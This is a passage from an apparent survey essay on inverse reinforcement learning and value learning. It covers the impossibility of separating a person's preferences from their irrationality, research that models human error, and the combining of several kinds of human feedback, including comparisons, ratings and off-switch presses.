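| Reversed | Does what the sensible planner would do with all rewards negated | Salad −1, cake 0 | Cake every time |

All five pairs predict every order correctly. If the sensible account is true, an AI with the greedy pair copies the person and loses 1 whenever the cakes are on display. This is the imitation that Christiano warned about, since under the greedy pair the person never makes a mistake and there is nothing to improve. An AI with the reversed pair does worse, losing 1 at every lunch.

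How much could an AI lose if it made no assumptions about the planner? Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for AI systems that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)).

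This follows from comparing any reward function R with its negative, −R. The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the difference between the highest and lowest total reward possible under R. If R is chosen to make this difference as large as possible, the difference equals the largest possible regret, and at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of that.

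In the lunch example, rewards range from −1 to 1, so an AI can lose at most 2 on one order. The theorem implies that every way of ordering has a worst-case expected loss of at least 1. Flipping a coin has a worst-case expected loss of exactly 1, so no method can guarantee a smaller one.

This applies only to the worst case. An AI that considers some reward functions much more plausible than others can expect to do far better, but it can't learn which ones are more plausible by watching the person.

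### Why more environments do not help

In 2016, Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity in IRL into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity, such as a constant added to every reward, is harmless. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing a person in too few environments, and it disappears once the learner has seen optimal behavior under all possible dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, which arises when the person may be irrational. They consider it worse because watching the person in many more environments may not remove it.

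In the previous section's example, the learner could infer from both towns' data that the cyclist's reward is 5 for arriving dry, −5 for arriving wet and 2 for taking the bus, but only because it assumed that the cyclist tends to pick the better option.

A second person could have the opposite rewards, −5 for arriving dry, 5 for arriving wet and −2 for the bus, and always pick the worse option. In the dry town, cycling is worth −3 to this person and the bus −2, so the person cycles. In the rainy town, cycling is worth 1, so the person takes the bus. The two people would behave identically in any town. An AI that maximized the opposite rewards would send the real cyclist by bus in the dry town and by bicycle in the rainy one.

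### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

No sensible observer would believe that a cyclist always does the worst thing. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this rule does not single out the right pair of goals and method for choosing actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A learner that applies Occam's razor in this form halves a pair's prior probability for every extra bit of length. The first step in their argument is that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a small addition to produce the person's policy. It therefore can't be much shorter than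 the shortest program for that policy. But a program for the policy also needs only a few extra lines to produce the greedy pair, in which the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The other two degenerate pairs are just as easy to build.

The second step is that a sensible pair is considerably more complex. If it needed 100 more bits than the greedy pair, the learner would favor the greedy pair by about 10³⁰ to 1. No later observation could change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behavior.

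The reversed pair is a separate problem because it differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs. The two are therefore nearly the same length, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first step, and the claim about the reversed pair, for any reasonable programming language. The condition is needed because one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair. They also consider other versions of the rule. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Counting only the reward function's complexity favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and counting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

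A small experiment supports the same conclusion. On Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2020), Rohin Shah described training a neural network to fit simulated behavior by learning a planner and a reward function together, with no further assumptions. An agent that maximized the learned reward earned about zero on average, as it would have with a random reward function. Neural networks tend to favor simple functions, so a preference for simplicity was not enough to infer the right reward here either.

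### The unproved half

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second step a conjecture and give three arguments for it. One is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible planner must specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

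They also argue that judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing a sensible pair requires answers to such questions, and the person's behavior doesn't provide them. Finally, they argue that people have looked for a simple method of reading values off behavior for a very long time and haven't found one.

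The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that none of this establishes the second step. The program for a degenerate pair includes a program for the person's policy, and perhaps the shortest way to write that policy is to describe what the person wants and how the person plans, then combine the two. Every degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair, and a learner searching from the simplest program upward would find the sensible pair first. Showing that the sensible pair is complicated is not enough, because human behavior is complicated too. Kokotajlo added that the argument would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, where one can split the history of the universe into absurd laws and absurd starting conditions that together produce the right events.

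Armstrong agreed that the first step has much stronger formal support. But a sensible pair contains information about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are, while the degenerate pairs contain almost none. The sensible pair must therefore be longer than the degenerate ones unless a short program can compute the mistakes from the behavior, and nobody has found such a program. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the behavior, such a program exists.

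Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives another reason why the comparison with physics fails. Nobody could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but this wouldn't matter, because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences, however, can predict the same behavior and still lead an AI to do completely different things. In an example from a comment below the post, an AI might decide that a person's coffee drinking is a mistake and help the person cut down. It might equally decide that not taking heroin is a mistake, since people who try it tend to want more.

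Kokotajlo is right that the second step lacks a proof, so it is still unknown whether simplicity alone would favor a degenerate pair over a sensible one. The objection affects neither the regret bound nor the theorem about compatible pairs. It also does little to rule out the reversed pair. Kokotajlo pointed out that "similar" complexity is not the same complexity, and a difference of ten bits would favor the simpler pair by about 1,000 to 1. However, a program that picks the lowest score is no longer than one that picks the highest, so the sensible pair is not guaranteed to be shorter.

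Kokotajlo doesn't actually believe simplicity is enough. He suspects that the simplest account of a human mind will have many parts and no clean division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which parts an AI should serve and which it should correct. Armstrong and Mindermann had reached a similar conclusion.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behavior can't supply these beliefs, a limit they compare to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They think it is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from noise and too weak to assume only simplicity, but they hope that a few well-chosen assumptions in between would let a learner infer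 the rest from data.

One possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. A poker player with a strong hand might call an opponent's bet because they want the money and judge from their cards that they will win. Or they might call because they want to flatter the opponent by losing, and judge from the opponent's confidence that they will lose. The action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are opposite. If the player were a computer program, we could find out which explanation is true by reading the code, as long as a variable labeled "probability of winning" actually represented that probability, but a brain has no such labels.

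Even complete knowledge of a machine's code may not be enough to determine what the machine wants. In the post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The same code fits three descriptions of the switch. It could act like coercive brain surgery, which stops the machine from doing what it wants. It could release the machine from a social obligation, so that it can do what it wants. Or it could change which button the machine enjoys pressing.

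People nevertheless make such judgments about each other all the time, and often agree. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people had little trouble recognizing and allowing for each other's poor planning. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

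Shah reaches a similar view in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* and suggests that people may have built-in expectations about how behavior relates to preferences, which developers could pass on to AI. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could distinguish a business owner who pursues profit from one who wants losses and is perfectly bad at getting them. Shah answered that the second description would not be believable because people so strongly expect others to pursue what they want. Another commenter proposed that people understand others by using their own, similar brains to simulate them, which would explain why they find it harder to infer the goals of people whose brains work in unusual ways.

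This makes the theorem less discouraging, since every human observer has the missing assumptions and AI could perhaps learn them from people. But agreement among people doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. Shah notes that people often misjudge each other, for example by supposing that others think as they do. The shared assumptions are probably most reliable for everyday choices, where people already do well and an AI has little to improve. They may be much less reliable for designing a city, the kind of task Christiano had in mind.

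### One problem or two?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about human irrationality is formally a result about ambiguity. If the planner is also unknown, every reward function is compatible with any data, so the data fail Skalse and colleagues' test for every decision in which the reward makes a difference. Results about which rewards are possible given a known planner are then a special case, because they depend on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

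Economists have treated reward ambiguity and misspecified models of human behavior as one problem for decades. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they ask whether a person's choices reveal a unique combination of rewards, beliefs about the world and discount factor. Without further restrictions, they don't. Economists and IRL researchers add different assumptions to get a unique answer because they use it for different purposes. Skalse and Abate also analyze ambiguity and misspecification together in their framework.

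Seen this way, research on mistakes and research on ambiguity trade off against each other, because strong assumptions about how people err leave less ambiguity but are more likely to be false. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives an example. If the learner assumes only that the person it watches is improving, so that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero, it can in general recover only the best action in each state. If it assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, it can recover the reward function to within a known error. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, and someone who is still learning doesn't.

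A robot with the right model of a person's irrationality can also learn more about the reward than it could from a perfectly rational person, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality*. In the previous section's example, a rational commuter goes to the office by way of the café under both the original rewards and the shaped ones, so the choice doesn't reveal which are correct. A shortsighted commuter, who considers only the next step, walks straight to the office under the original rewards, where that step earns 5 and the walk to the café earns 0. Under the shaped rewards, those steps earn 3 and 7, so the same commuter heads for the café. The benefit depends on the bias, since a known bias can also hide what the best plan is, as in Skalse and Abate's gym example. It also depends on getting the model right, because Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically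 irrational person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing from the behavior.

The theorem therefore only partly supports Christiano's position. It confirms that accurate prediction isn't enough to determine what people want. But it also shows that researchers can't learn an error model from behavior alone, which would be the most obvious way to get one. Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that a method must either assume a behavior model or learn from examples in which the person's reward is already known. In both cases someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. A psychologist can measure precisely how long people like Alice put off writing, but that doesn't show whether the delay is a bias or a preference for working under pressure.

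Faced with the same difficulty, Skalse and Abate instead ask how much error the inference can tolerate, because they expect even the best behavior model to contain some. Rough models of human mistakes may be good enough if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function. But if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, even steady progress on modeling those mistakes may not make the learned rewards safe to use.

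## What attempts to model human error have achieved

The case for prioritizing models of human error depends on whether researchers can build ones that work. They can't infer such a model from behavior alone, so every method adds other information. Some researchers build in a bias that psychologists have already described. Others give the learner the person's goals in a few practice tasks, or assume that people do fairly well most of the time. These additions often help a lot in small tasks.

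### Writing in a known bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) hand-codes hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into a model of human behavior. The simulated person walks around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a nearby donut shop can tempt the person even if they prefer the café overall.

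The person chooses noisily and, as in the gym example, may be naive or sophisticated about their own discounting. The learner is not told which type the person is. It considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type, and computes how likely each is to produce the observed route. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only because the list of possible planners is short and contains no absurd ones.

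Suppose the person takes the shortest route toward the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. The learner concludes that the person is either very noisy or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. In another test, the person ate donuts twice and once reached the café by a long detour that avoided the donut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café.

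They then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The results were clearer when 120 people had already seen evidence that the person liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the donut stop, and avoiding it as the best explanation of the detour. Without that evidence, people more often suggested that the person liked one donut shop better or didn't know the noodle shop was closed. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

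### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

People can also act sensibly on false beliefs about the world. A driver who skids on ice wanted to stop but misjudged the road. In *Where Do You Think You’re Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine infer such beliefs from a person's behavior and then use them to work out what the person wants. The same kind of error matters when someone rating an AI has a false belief about what it did.

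Their algorithm starts with tasks whose rewards the learner knows. It assumes the person follows a Boltzmann-type rule, with values calculated from the dynamics the person imagines instead of the real ones. It finds the imagined dynamics that make the observed actions most likely, then holds them fixed while inferring rewards in new tasks. A single practice task isn't enough, because any action makes sense for someone who believes every action leads straight to the goal. Practice tasks with different goals rule out that explanation, since the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in all of them.

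In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues' method recovered the rewards of a person with false beliefs, while standard IRL failed to. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than theirs. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

They also tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. According to the algorithm, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. A software assistant then worked out where a player expected each action to take the craft, and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement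 that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This evidence is valuable because nobody programmed the players' mistakes. But it shows that the inferred beliefs were useful for helping people land when their goal of landing was already known. The model of their beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers. Reddy and colleagues say the algorithm could in principle learn without known rewards, but that in practice this usually made the right beliefs too hard to find.

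### Plans that stop short

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random slips, but many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead, as when people lock themselves out of the house. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out the partial plan, and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

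The learner keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that match the person's actions, and drops the unlikely ones. It does not have to compute the perfect solution for every goal, which is too slow in large worlds. In a maze puzzle, the learner took about 0.9 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard Boltzmann learner.

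The maze contains three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way and can no longer collect the other keys needed to reach the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the players' goals in ten such recordings. The participants' guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new model's and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann learner's.

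The Boltzmann learner in this comparison had an unrealistic advantage because it received the observed routes before it started planning. In a separate test on simulated players, with the same advantage, it ranked the right gem first 80% of the time after three quarters of the route, compared with 74% for the new model. The new model was therefore better mainly because it was faster and interpreted failures as people do. On routes by five real people, the new model ranked the right gem first 79% of the time.

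Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, added two more kinds of mistake. Their simulated person may briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, for example by stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear", or may carry out an action they didn't intend. In the maze, where the goals were too simple to confuse, the combined model's guesses correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. Removing limited planning made the model do much worse when the player planned badly, as did removing accidental actions when the player slipped. The combined model did slightly worse than simpler ones on slips alone.

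So one model can handle several kinds of mistakes at once. But Alanqary and colleagues chose its settings to match human guesses as closely as possible, so the correlation measures how well the model reproduces people's judgments of others. In both studies, the learner was given a short list of possible goals. Picking one gem out of three is much easier than finding a reward function, and the list excluded perverse answers, such as that the player enjoys getting stuck.

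### Learning the biases from data

Handwritten models cover only the mistakes that someone has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner, which they represented as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. When they know the reward, they can adjust the network until its policy matches the person's. Once they have a planner, they can hold it fixed and adjust the reward instead.

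Doing both without further assumptions runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. It still doesn't rule out the reversed pair, so they needed one more assumption and tried two:

- The learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others.
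- The person is close to optimal. The planner first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then the learner adjusted planner and rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations.

The tests used 12 simulated people in grid worlds. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an AI earned by planning with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learner predicted an optimal person's actions after the grid's walls had moved.

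| Learner's model of the person | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 64% |
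| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Among the networks, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. But the exact planner, which uses a conventional planning algorithm, beat every learned planner for four of the five people who were biased but not noisy. It earned at least 96% for each of the four, even though it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. When people were noisy, the exact planner could do much worse, earning only 9% for a Boltzmann-rational person. The planner that was learned with known rewards never earned less than 79%.

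Shah and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost by using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That conclusion applies to the neural planners of 2019. Better planners should reduce the loss, but they would still need assumptions. Without the near-optimal start, the learner predicted actions better than any other, but the reward it learned was almost worthless, as Shah later described on Filan's podcast.

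### Why a known mistake can be informative

A good error model may do more than correct for mistakes. Chan and colleagues, who found that a correctly modeled irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a rational one, explain this with *mutual information*:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π).

Here θ is the reward function and π is the person's policy. H(θ) measures the learner's uncertainty about the reward before it observes any behavior, and H(θ | π) measures the uncertainty that remains given the whole policy. The difference is the most any learner could find out about the reward from the person's behavior. Rational people often act the same way under many different rewards, and then their behavior removes little uncertainty.

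Noisy choices can reveal more about a person's reward than rational ones. The Boltzmann-rational commuter occasionally walks the direct route, and the frequency of those walks shows how much better the detour is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with arbitrarily many candidate rewards, the Boltzmann policy identifies the right one exactly, while the rational policy gives no information about which is right.

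Other irrationalities can have the same effect. Chan and colleagues simulated people who, for example, were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or cared only about the best moment of an experience. In small random environments, with enough data, nearly every type of bias revealed more about the person's reward than rational behavior did, if the bias had the right strength. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

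In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the learner needed two bits of information to identify the right one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing, because they merged between two cars under every reward function. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about one bit, because they left the road to overtake when speed mattered a great deal and merged otherwise. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

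These gains depend on a correct model, but in the simulations a partly correct one was often useful. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random noise. Knowing that a person was shortsighted also helped, even when the learner used the wrong formula for shortsightedness. How fast errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the model is a separate question.

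### People who are still learning

The models above treat a person's way of making mistakes as fixed. But someone who joins a streaming service may try several genres before finding that they like thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The observer sees each choice but not how much the person enjoyed it, and updates its estimate of the reward as it goes.

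One version assumes only that the person is a *no-regret* learner. Their regret after T choices, meaning the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per choice shrinks toward zero. The observer can simply guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. An AI that acts on this guess repeats each of the person's choices one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most f(T) + 1. In an environment with several states, the AI repeats the person's last action in each state, and the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of states.

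This amounts to delayed imitation, so the AI is guaranteed to do about as well as the person but not better. The observer also can't always learn more than which action is best. Suppose a user watches only thrillers. They may like only thrillers, or they may like every genre equally. In both cases they have no regret and the observer sees the same data, so its guess about their preferences will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case, however long it watches.

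The other version assumes that the person makes Boltzmann choices based on their current estimate of each option's reward, and that this estimate approaches the truth over time. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and calculates

R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p) + constant,

where p(a) is the share of past choices that went to option a, and β is 1 divided by the temperature. If a user with β = 1 has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, the observer infers that thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than comedies and ln 6, or about 1.79, more than westerns.

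Errors in this estimate come from random variation in a limited number of choices and from the person's early misjudgments, which stay in the record. If the person's total misjudgment after T choices grows like √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The guarantee is weak for options the person rarely chooses, because a small error in a small share changes its logarithm a lot. With several states, the guarantee gives more weight to states the person visits more often. The four researchers conjecture that an observer could also closely match the probabilities of the person's eventual choices, but they haven't proved it.

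The work combines research on human error with the mathematics of reward ambiguity, two approaches that often seem to be rivals. It models how an imperfect person acts, an idea taken from the research on error. It uses the mathematics of ambiguity to study which facts about the reward the data can determine and to measure the distance between two reward functions.

Both versions assume that the important mistakes fade with experience, but some don't. A person who gives in to the same temptation every day keeps losing reward at the same rate, so they are not a no-regret learner, and their choices don't approach Boltzmann choices based on what they really want. The results therefore cover beginners' errors but not the lasting biases that worried Christiano. The four researchers acknowledge that knowing only the person's best action in the old environment may be of little use if the AI is meant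 to act in a new one.

### Language models as models of human choice

Large datasets and language models have made it much easier to predict what people will do. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' own models did.

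Centaur learned to predict people's next choice in laboratory tasks from data that did not mark which choices were mistakes. For those tasks, it is a step toward the complete table of human behavior in Christiano's thought experiment, which also does not identify mistakes.

Some language models have learned some of the assumptions that people use to understand each other. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024) reports that several leading models of the time overestimated how closely people's choices between gambles would follow expected value. Yet when the models inferred preferences from someone's choices, their answers agreed closely with those of human judges, who also tend to assume that others are rational. This makes language models a readily available source of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said were missing, but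 a learner that relies on such a model could also repeat people's misjudgments of each other.

A model that predicts what people do more accurately can even be worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove this with a small numerical example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. The same proof works for a waiter guessing whether guests want a light meal or a filling one. Of three guests who want a light meal, two order salad and one orders soup. Of six who want a filling meal, two order soup and four order stew. The waiter initially assumes that both wants are equally common.

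In an accurate model, a third of each group orders soup, while in a less accurate one, two thirds of the guests who want a filling meal order it. The accurate model assigns the nine orders four times the probability that the other does, but it leaves the waiter undecided about what the three guests who ordered soup want. The less accurate model gives a probability of 2/3 that each of them wants a filling meal, and two of the three do. The waiter's probability of getting all nine guests right is therefore 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the less accurate one, whose error happens to cancel the waiter's mistaken belief that both wants are equally common.

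Milli and Dragan found a similar pattern in data from 60 people who walked through colored grids. Some were told only to score points, and others knew that another person would learn from their route. A model that allowed for deliberate teaching predicted the teachers' routes better than one that assumed they were only trying to score points. But a robot using the teaching model was no better at inferring which colors were safe, and it was clearly worse when people weren't teaching. Only 70% of the teachers fit the teaching model better than the point-scoring one. A mixture of the two models further improved the robot's predictions but not its inferences.

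Behavioral data could be more useful when it comes from experiments that set the reward. Many psychology experiments pay participants for points, so researchers know roughly what reward each person was pursuing. These experiments could supply the tasks with known rewards that the methods of Shah and colleagues and of Reddy and colleagues require. Researchers would still have to assume that participants cared mainly about the points, and that people make the same mistakes outside the laboratory.

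### Small tasks and missing answers

Some of this work goes beyond single biases or small problems. Evans and colleagues combined two kinds of error, and Alanqary and colleagues combined three. One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests, about attacks on computer servers, has roughly 10³⁰ possible states, though only 20 possible goals. So far, the methods have worked better with large numbers of states than with open-ended goals.

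Larger experiments would not fully answer the objection, because nobody knows a real person's true rewards, so the results can't be checked against them. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulated people. If experimenters misunderstand their subjects' biases, they will misjudge what the subjects want, and a learner with the same misunderstanding will appear to succeed. Researchers who study real people avoid the problem by assigning the goal, as in *Lunar Lander*, or by asking other people to judge it. Both methods work best when the goal is already fairly obvious.

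Error models can therefore already help with tasks where people agree on what counts as success, such as steering a vehicle or finding the right key. There is little evidence on whether they can help with designing a city or running a company. More capable AI will probably improve the planning and prediction parts of these methods quickly. But the more flexible methods also need known rewards, which more capable AI will not provide by itself. For real people, those rewards have to come from someone saying what they wanted.

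## The case for collecting richer feedback

Supporters of richer feedback think researchers have relied too much on one kind of data. A person's actions may fit many goals, and a person who compares two clips may misjudge what happened in them. If people can also correct an AI, rate it, stop it and explain what they want, each kind of feedback can provide information that the others don't. Mistakes should also do less harm, because people err in different ways when they steer a robot, compare videos or write a sentence.

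### Every kind of feedback as a choice

To combine channels, a learner has to translate them into a common form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. The learner needs to know the *choice set* C, which contains everything the person could have done or said instead. It also needs a *grounding function* ψ, which turns each option into robot behavior, because a reward function gives no value to a sentence or a button press. The probability that the person picks option c follows the Boltzmann formula from the lunch example:

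exp(r(ψ(c))/T) / Σ exp(r(ψ(c′))/T),

where r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behavior that c stands for, and T is again the temperature.

Someone who compares two clips is choosing between those clips. Someone who demonstrates a route is choosing it from all the routes they could have taken. Pressing an off switch means choosing the robot's route so far followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone means choosing the route the robot had planned.

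An instruction is a choice among the things the person might have said. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay still. Even a spotless carpet beside a paved path counts as feedback, since people must have chosen not to walk on it.

The learner scores a reward function by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices under that function. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request next, based on how much it expects to learn from each. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

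### Coffee and the rug

Suppose a robot brings coffee to a desk. A delivery is worth g to the robot's owner, driving across the rug adds c (which may be negative), standing still is worth 0, and the temperature is 1. The owner prefers a delivery around the rug to one across it 95% of the time. The two deliveries differ in value only by c, so c = −ln(0.95/0.05), or about −3. Both include g, so it can't be estimated from these comparisons.

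On other days the robot heads across the rug, and the owner can switch it off or let it continue. Letting it continue is worth g + c, and the owner does so 73% of the time, so g + c = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This fits both an owner who values the coffee at 4 and the rug crossing at -3, and one who values the coffee at 1 and doesn't care about the rug.

Now the robot must choose between delivering coffee by the route around the rug and staying on its charger, which is worth 2 to the owner. It should go if g is more than 2. Neither the comparisons nor the off switch can settle this alone, but together they show that g is about 4, so the robot should go.

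The owner could have given the same information without an off switch by comparing a delivery across the rug with standing still. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports more generally that, when feedback is error-free, comparisons between any two routes leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections, which only relate routes with the same starting point. With unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the person, other kinds of feedback would therefore add little. The case for them is that people have limited time, nobody thinks of every useful comparison, and owners will press off switches anyway.

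### Learning from four kinds of feedback at once

*MAVRL* applies this approach with neural networks. One network estimates the reward of each action in each state and how uncertain that estimate is. Separate formulas connect these rewards to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. In the rating formula, a person gives a clip a particular rating, such as 4 out of 5, when its total reward plus some noise falls between two thresholds, which the learner estimates. In the formula for stops, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the AI's poor actions add up. Training searches for rewards that make all the feedback likely, so nobody has to decide by hand how many ratings equal one demonstration.

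The tests used simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three control tasks. A score of 100 means the AI did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than chance. With all four kinds of feedback, the AI averaged at least 93 on every task, whereas with any single kind it scored below 50 on at least one. But in *Lunar Lander* it did better with demonstrations alone, scoring 116 compared with 94 for the full combination.

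The combination also had more data in total. When every method received the same total amount of data, combinations matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on the control tasks. In the grid worlds, one informative kind often did better than a mixture of all four.

In further tests, the learner had wrong assumptions about how noisy people were. For example, the simulated people answered comparisons more randomly than the learner assumed. The table shows average scores over ten runs in a grid world with a cliff, where the combination scored 100 when the learner's assumptions were correct.

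| Feedback with the wrong noise assumption | Alone, correct assumption | Alone, wrong assumption | All four kinds, wrong assumption about this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |

The other channels almost fully made up for wrong assumptions about comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for wrong assumptions about demonstrations. When the assumptions about all four were wrong, the score was 43. These results are encouraging for random noise, but they don't cover a bias that affects every channel in the same direction, such as an impulse toward cake that also raises a person's ratings of cake.

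*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares how well people's past choices and their written instructions predict their later choices. In the study, 267 people in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the instructions, compared with 65% with no information about the person.

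The main problem was putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's first 13 choices, its predictions from those instructions were 73% accurate. People were also poor judges of which channel represented them better. Among those for whom the channel made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than guessing. This weakens a proposal by Jeon and colleagues that robots should treat a person's choice of channel as further evidence of what that person wants.

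### A behavior model for every channel

The main objection to richer feedback is that every new channel needs its own behavior model, which can be wrong. In the lunch example, a wrong temperature only rescaled the reward, but with two channels it can change the decision. Suppose the robot's owner compares routes calmly, with a temperature of 1/4, but uses the off switch in a hurry, with a temperature of 1. The 95% preference then means c is only about −0.74, so g is about 1.74 and the robot should stay on its charger. A learner that assumed a temperature of 1 for both channels would send the robot out.

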